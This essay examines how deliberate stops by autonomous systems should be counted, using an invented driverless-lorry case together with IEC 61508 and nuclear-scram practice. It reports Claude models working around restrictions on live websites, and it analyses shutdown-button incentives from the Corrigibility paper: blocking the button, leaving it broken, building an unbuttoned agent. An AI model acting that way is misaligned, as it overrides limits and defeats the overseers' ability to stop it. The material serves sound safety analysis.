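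Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on simulated tasks with risky tools, and explicitly told some of the agents to quit if they were unsure. Another language model graded safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3, to show both the safety gained and the helpfulness lost by quitting. The instruction raised the average safety score by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Because the tools were simulated and a model did the grading, the results may not carry over to real work.

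In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, the models met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

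A test that checks only whether an agent finished its task would score such a workaround as a success and a justified halt as a failure. This would give the agent an incentive not to halt, much as the nuclear industry feared that counting manual scrams would discourage operators from shutting down reactors. Training on such scores could be worse than testing with them, because it would make workarounds more likely.

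### Shutdown in an agent's objective

Giving too many points for stopping overcorrects and causes the opposite problem. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses this theoretically, using an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected score and has a shutdown button its operators may press.

Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 points and the operators have a 30 per cent chance of pressing the button before then. The agent could also block the button or press it itself, either of which would cost it 1 point of effort. If shutdown is worth S points, its expected scores are:

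- leaving the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × S
- blocking it: 10 − 1 = 9
- pressing it: S − 1

| Points for shutdown | Leave it alone | Block it | Press it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 | Block it |
| 9 | 9.7 | 9 | 8 | Leave it alone |
| 14 | 11.2 | 9 | 13 | Press it |

The agent leaves the button alone only if shutdown is worth between about 6.7 and 11.4 points. If the agent loses just 0.1 points by interfering, the range shrinks to between about 9.7 and 10.1. A more capable agent would probably find it easier to interfere, so its designers would have to set the value of shutdown more precisely.

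The paper examines a method called utility indifference, which sets the value automatically. When the operators press the button, the agent receives a correction that makes up for the points it would otherwise have expected. Here shutdown would be worth 10 points, the same as finishing, so the agent would gain nothing by blocking the button or pressing the button itself.

If the correction depends on how well the agent does when nobody presses the button, it can create a new incentive to get the button pressed. Suppose good and bad days are equally common, and the job is worth 10 points on a good day and 4 on a bad one. An agent that leaves the button alone averages 7 points. If it can arrange for someone to press the button on every bad day, the days without a press are all good days, worth 10 points each. The correction then raises each bad day to 10 points as well, so the agent averages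 10.

Soares and colleagues considered other versions of the correction that avoid this problem, but an indifferent agent still has no reason to keep its shutdown button working. If the button's wire breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's score by 0.1 points, the agent will leave it broken. It might also build a second agent that has no button. They conclude that none of the proposals they examined meets all the requirements for a safe shutdown.

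These results apply to an agent that maximises a fixed score. A language model learns from scores during training but does not necessarily pursue them afterwards, so designers cannot use the results to predict what a particular model will do. The results still give them a reason to keep the stop mechanism outside the agent's control and to have people test it regularly, as they would a shutdown valve.

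## Should a deliberate stop count as success or failure?

People record deliberate stops in very different ways, and an invented event makes the differences easier to see. A driverless lorry is carrying chilled food along a motorway at 90 km/h (25 metres per second). If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs this distance to stop:

0.5 × 25 + 25² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 91 metres

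An autonomous lorry is delivering food. Its forward lidar normally detects a stationary car at 200 metres, but water has leaked into the housing and is corroding the electronics, so the range has dropped to 80 metres and is still falling. The monitoring software detects the drop, and the lorry pulls onto the hard shoulder, stops with its hazard lights on and calls for help. A technician replaces the lidar, and the food arrives three hours late.

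There are at least four ways to describe this stop:

- It was a failure, because the lorry did not deliver on time.
- It was a success, because the safety function worked.
- It was a failure, but a harmless one.
- The verdict depends on which function, and which part of the system, someone is judging.

### A failure of service

The customer ordered a delivery by a certain time and did not get it. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a service failure because the service deviated from correct service. *Failure of Engineering Artifacts* (Del Frate, 2012) quotes a simpler definition from software engineering, under which a product fails when it does not meet the customer's expectation.

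The best argument for counting a deliberate stop as a failure is that it gives the company a reason to fix the fault behind it. Del Frate, a philosopher of technology, found that engineers generally want to avoid failures whatever their consequences. If a lorry stops because of a leak and its load of food arrives late, the delay does little damage, but the same leak may be developing in hundreds of other lorries.

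Customer satisfaction is a poor test, though. One critic of the definition pointed out that customers may be happy with a product that performs below its specification. If the lorry had driven on half blind and arrived on time, the customer would not have complained. A company that measured only service would therefore reward the more dangerous choice.

The older IEC definition of a fault excluded an inability to perform during "planned actions". This exclusion probably fits scheduled maintenance better than the lorry's stop, because although its designers planned the response, nobody had planned for the lorry to stop that day.

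### A success of the safety function

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson separates a system's requirements, which come from its mission, from the constraints on how it may carry out that mission. The lorry's mission is to deliver food, and one constraint is that it must be able to stop within the distance it can see. When it pulled over, it met this constraint but not the delivery requirement.

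Leveson argues that safety and reliability can conflict when a system has to choose between entering a fail-safe state and continuing at higher risk. In a Communications of the ACM column, she adds that a system's inability to meet its requirements is not the same as a hazard or an accident.

Some parts even exist to stop things. Del Frate's thesis, *Failure* (2014), gives the example of a shear pin, which should snap under an overload to protect the rest of the machine. A pin that does not snap has failed, just like a drive shaft that snaps under a normal load. Likewise, the lorry's monitoring software would have failed if the lorry had kept going.

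Success at stopping cannot be the only measure, because a system can be safe without doing its job. A lorry that never leaves the depot satisfies every constraint on its driving, and Leveson notes that the surest protection against the accidental detonation of a nuclear bomb is not to build one.

Safety constraints can also conflict. Leveson's example is a train whose doors must stay shut unless it is at a platform, but must open anywhere in an evacuation. Similarly, the lorry must not drive with impaired sensing, but it should not stand beside fast traffic for hours. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) contrasts nuclear plants with aircraft in how far they can rely on shutdown. A lorry is between the two, because it can nearly always stop but may not find a good place to do so.

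### A harmless failure

IEC 61508's term "safe failure" seems to fit this stop, which delayed a delivery but hurt nobody. Recording it as a safe failure would keep the fault visible without treating it as seriously as a brake failure.

However, "safe failure" refers to unneeded stops, and here the demand was real. If the safety function is to stop the lorry when its lidar range is too short, then the leak created the demand and the function worked. If the safety function is to detect obstacles and brake, then the lidar had a dangerous failure, which the diagnostics detected. The stop would be a safe failure only if the lidar had been working properly and the monitoring software had wrongly detected a problem.

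Whether a stop is "harmless" also depends on what counts as harm. Ladkin points out that IEC 61508 counts only injury and damage to health. In November 2007, an Airbus A340 overran the runway at Quito, Ecuador, and had to be scrapped, but nobody was hurt. This was an accident under the US aviation definition but not a "hazardous event" under IEC 61508. If the lorry's refrigeration failed on the hard shoulder and the whole load spoiled, the stop would still be harmless in the standard's sense, though the owner of the food might count the loss as harm.

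### A verdict that depends on the function and the level

The lidar failed, the monitoring software worked and the lorry missed its delivery. In *Ontological analysis of malfunctions*, Compagno and Borgo (2024) argue that anyone analysing a failure has to choose a level of detail and establish whether the problem is internal to the item being analysed. The leak in the lidar, for example, is an internal problem for the lidar but an external one for the monitoring software.

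Even for a single part, engineers use "failure" in several senses. Del Frate's thesis distinguishes three:

- **Function-based:** the item can no longer perform a required function.
- **Specification-based:** the item can no longer perform as specified, even though people have used it within its stated operating conditions.
- **Material-based:** a permanent change in the item's materials leaves it unable to perform as specified, or makes that much more likely.

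The table applies them to the lidar, assuming that its specification requires a range of 150 metres. The lorry stops in every case.

| Why the lorry stopped | Function-based failure | Specification-based failure | Material-based failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water corrodes the electronics in normal use, and the range falls to 80 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mud covers the lens because the company skipped the required cleaning | Yes | No | No |
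| The lens coating wears unusually fast, but the range is still 160 m | No | No | Yes |
| The monitoring software misreads a healthy lidar | No | No | No |

Engineers do describe worn but working parts, like the lidar, as failures. Del Frate describes a swing bridge that had worked as expected for six months when a routine inspection found wear on the shafts of its castors. The investigators called the parts "failed" and replaced them. The worn lidar also needs replacing, but the replacement could have waited until the lorry reached its depot.

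*The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (Baker, 2009) argues that an artefact malfunctions only if it fails when a competent operator is trying to use it for its purpose, in conditions it was designed for. A car that has run out of petrol has not malfunctioned. On this account the corroded lidar malfunctioned, but the muddy one arguably did not, because a competent company would have cleaned it.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish *dysfunction*, in which an artefact does not do its job as well as it should, from *misfunction*, in which it may do its job but has avoidable, unwanted side effects. Their example of misfunction is a camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the user. Similarly, a lorry that delivered its food but endangered everyone ahead of it would be misfunctioning.

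An autonomous lorry that deliberately stops and misses one delivery is not dysfunctional for that reason alone. Floridi and colleagues call an item dysfunctional only if it is less reliable or effective than people can justifiably expect of its type. If a lorry stops every 5,000 km when its model averages one stop every 100,000 km, something is wrong with that lorry, but if every lorry of that model stops every 5,000 km, the design is poor.

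A product can fail as a type even if many of the items work. In the early 1980s, Ford introduced an ignition module with a target of no more than 1.6 returns per 100 installed. Del Frate reports that many modules worked well, but returns were so far above the target that Ford issued a recall. Similarly, a model of lorry could be a failure because it has to stop so often, even if every stop is the right decision.

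The misread lidar in the last row raises the question of whether software can malfunction. Floridi and colleagues argue that a copy of a program cannot, because it only does what its design makes it do. The mistake must then be in the design, and every lorry running that version would have it. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument rests on two assumptions about software and its creators, one of which they call "complete control". They also note that the argument would give software engineers wider responsibilities than the makers of other products.

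The distinction between having a malfunction and malfunctioning is more useful for record-keeping. Toyoshima and Jansen's *Malfunctioning Artifacts* (2025) illustrates it with a car whose ignition plug is soaked in fuel. The car has a malfunction even if nobody wants to drive it, but it is malfunctioning only when someone tries to start it and cannot. The lidar may have had its malfunction for days while the lorry was parked, in which case a company that records only stops will get the date of the malfunction wrong.

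Of the four answers, this one seems the most accurate because it leaves room for the others where they apply. It is also the easiest to abuse. A company could talk about its monitoring software after an embarrassing stop and about safety after a late delivery. To prevent this, the company would have to publish in advance which functions it will judge and at which level.

### How existing schemes would record the stop

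Regulators and engineers created many existing schemes for other equipment, so these schemes apply to the lorry only by analogy. The table also shows what would change if the technician found nothing wrong with the lidar.

| Scheme | Lidar really degraded | Lidar healthy | How it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Dangerous detected failure of the lidar, then a correct stop | Safe failure | By analogy |
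| OREDA (offshore equipment) | Critical failure | Critical failure | By analogy |
| EU rail accident precursors | Not counted, because the failure was right-side | Not counted | By analogy |
| US reactor scrams | One unplanned shutdown | One unplanned shutdown | By analogy |
| In-flight engine shutdowns | One shutdown | One shutdown | By analogy |
| AI tests that score only accuracy | 0 points, the same as for a crash | 0 points | By analogy |
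| US federal crash reports | Not counted | Not counted | Directly |
| California's stoppage data | Not counted, because the data cover taxis | Not counted | Directly |
| EU rules for automated vehicles | Probably not counted | Probably not counted | Directly |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not counted as a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition | Not counted | Directly, once in force |

Only the IEC 61508 entry depends on whether the lidar was faulty. The schemes that apply directly to the lorry would probably record nothing in either case, so an authority that relied on them would not learn about the leak.

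### When stopping is the right decision

None of these entries shows whether the lorry's decision was good, because that depends on the information available to its software at the time, not on what happened later.

Suppose that stopping costs S, and that driving on leads to a loss L with probability p. Driving on then costs p × L on average. If stopping prevents the loss, it is worthwhile when S is less than p × L, which means:

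p > S ÷ L

If S is 1 and L is 200, measured in the same unit, the lorry should stop when the probability of a crash is above 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5 per cent.

Suppose that lorries stop in 200 cases where the probability of a crash is exactly at the threshold. The stops cost 200 in total and prevent, on average, one crash that would also have cost 200. In the other 199 cases the lorry would have arrived safely, so the stop will look needless afterwards. All 200 decisions were equally sound, because the information available at the time did not show which lorry would have crashed.

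The lidar may have been degraded in all 199 of those stops, so they are not false alarms. Counting a stop as correct only if it prevented a crash would misclassify nearly all of them.

A bad decision can also look good in hindsight. A lorry that drives on despite a 2 per cent risk arrives safely 49 times out of 50, but the expected loss from driving on is 0.02 × 200 = 4, four times the loss from stopping.

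The costs should include those that fall on other people. If the company pays the full cost of a stop but only a quarter of the cost of a crash, its own threshold for stopping is a crash probability of 1 ÷ 50, or 2 per cent. Its vehicles would then keep driving in many cases where everyone else would be better off if they stopped.

### Stops that carry their own risk

Another vehicle could hit the lorry on the hard shoulder. If this happens with probability q and causes a loss H, stopping costs S + q × H on average, and the rule becomes:

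p > (S + q × H) ÷ L

If a crash on the shoulder would be as bad as the one the lorry is trying to avoid, H equals L and the threshold is S ÷ L + q. The table keeps S at 1 and L at 200.

| Risk of a crash after stopping | Threshold for stopping |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 5.5% |

A lorry that can pull onto a wide, well-lit shoulder should therefore stop for a much smaller danger than one that can only reach a narrow verge beyond a bend. Sending help faster also lowers the level of danger that justifies a stop.

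The rule compares stopping only with driving on as before, but a third option may be better. Suppose a crash costs 200 and driving on at 90 km/h carries a 2 per cent risk of one, for an average cost of 4. Stopping on a shoulder costs 1, plus 0.2 for a 1 in 1,000 crash risk, for a total of 1.2. At 60 km/h the lorry needs only about 43 metres to stop, well within its lidar's 80-metre range. If driving to the depot at that speed costs 0.3 in lost time and has a 0.2 per cent crash risk, its average cost is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the lowest of the three.

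But the lidar's range is still falling, and it could drop below 43 metres on the way. If this raises the risk of the slow drive to 1 per cent, the drive's expected loss is 2.3 and stopping on the shoulder is better.

### What counting does to behaviour

A company that is penalized for each recorded stop has a reason to stop less often. In the formula, the penalty adds to S. Ignoring the risk on the shoulder, a penalty of 1 per stop raises the company's threshold from 0.5 to 1 per cent.

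Suppose its lorries then face 1,000 cases, each with a 0.8 per cent risk of a crash. Stopping every time would cost 1,000 and prevent about eight crashes costing 1,600 in total, a net benefit of 600. With the penalty, stopping would cost the company 2,000, which is more than the crashes would, so the company would do better to drive on.

If deliberate stops count as failures, operators may avoid making them. The nuclear industry had this worry about manual scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns triggered by operators). The NRC's pilot program did not settle the question, so the size of the effect is unknown. Counting stops across a large group, as regulators do with in-flight engine shutdowns, should weaken any one operator's incentive to avoid them.

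Not counting stops creates a different problem, because an event that ends safely can hide a serious fault. In June 1972, a DC-10 airliner lost a cargo door over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the passenger floor collapsed, damaging control cables, but the pilot managed to land. According to Leveson, US investigators and engineers at a subcontractor recommended design changes, but the manufacturer blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door. In 1974, another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

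How an event is labelled can matter as much as whether anyone records it. In April 1994, a China Airlines A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. Earlier incidents had led to a fix for the flight control computers, but investigators had not labelled the computer problem a "cause" of those incidents. The fix was therefore recommended but not mandatory, and the airline put it off.

The same could happen with the leaking lidar. If the company records each stop as a "successful safety response" without looking for the cause, it may discover the leak only when a lidar fails too quickly for the monitoring software to react.

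### Separate counts

A single total cannot show both how often lorries stop and how well they decide when to stop. A regulator could instead ask for five figures: demands, correct stops, false stops, missed stops and stops followed by harm. A demand is any condition on a published list, such as a lidar range too short for the lorry's speed. The table compares two invented fleets that drive the same distance.

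| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | 400 | 400 |
| Correct stops | 380 | 300 |
| False stops | 120 | 200 |
| Missed stops | 20 | 100 |
| Stops followed by harm | 2 | 10 |

Fleet B missed 25 per cent of its demands and Fleet A only 5 per cent, and Fleet B's stops were five times as likely to lead to harm. A simple count would still rank the fleets equally, because both stopped 500 times. If false stops and missed stops were counted separately, a company that just made its lorries less likely to stop would record fewer false stops but more missed ones.

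One objection is that investigating every stop takes too long. If an engineer needs three hours for each, 500 stops take 1,500 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work. Missed stops are even harder to count because the lorry keeps going, so someone has to search the sensor logs or test the lidars in a workshop. A regulator could let companies investigate a random sample instead. With a sample of 100 of Fleet A's stops, the estimated share of false stops would usually be within about 8 percentage points of the true figure, 24 per cent. That is accurate enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to rank similar fleets.

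The more serious objection is that some stops are hard to classify. If drifting smoke blocks the lidar, one engineer might record a correct stop and another a false one, just as engineers can disagree about a flame detector that reacts to a welder's torch. A company classifying its own stops would be tempted to call the doubtful ones correct. To guard against this, it could have an outsider check a sample and report how many stops nobody could classify.

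Any count of harm after a stop also needs a clear boundary. Ladkin imagines cycling out of his driveway and being hit by a car coming round the corner on the wrong side of the road. Riding out was one cause of the injury, but hardly the one an investigator should focus on. IEC 61508 gives no guidance on how close the causal link must be. The same problem arises when a driver crashes in the queue behind the stopped lorry. The simplest rule would be to record every injury and every delayed emergency vehicle within a fixed distance of the lorry until someone removes it, and leave investigators to determine the cause.
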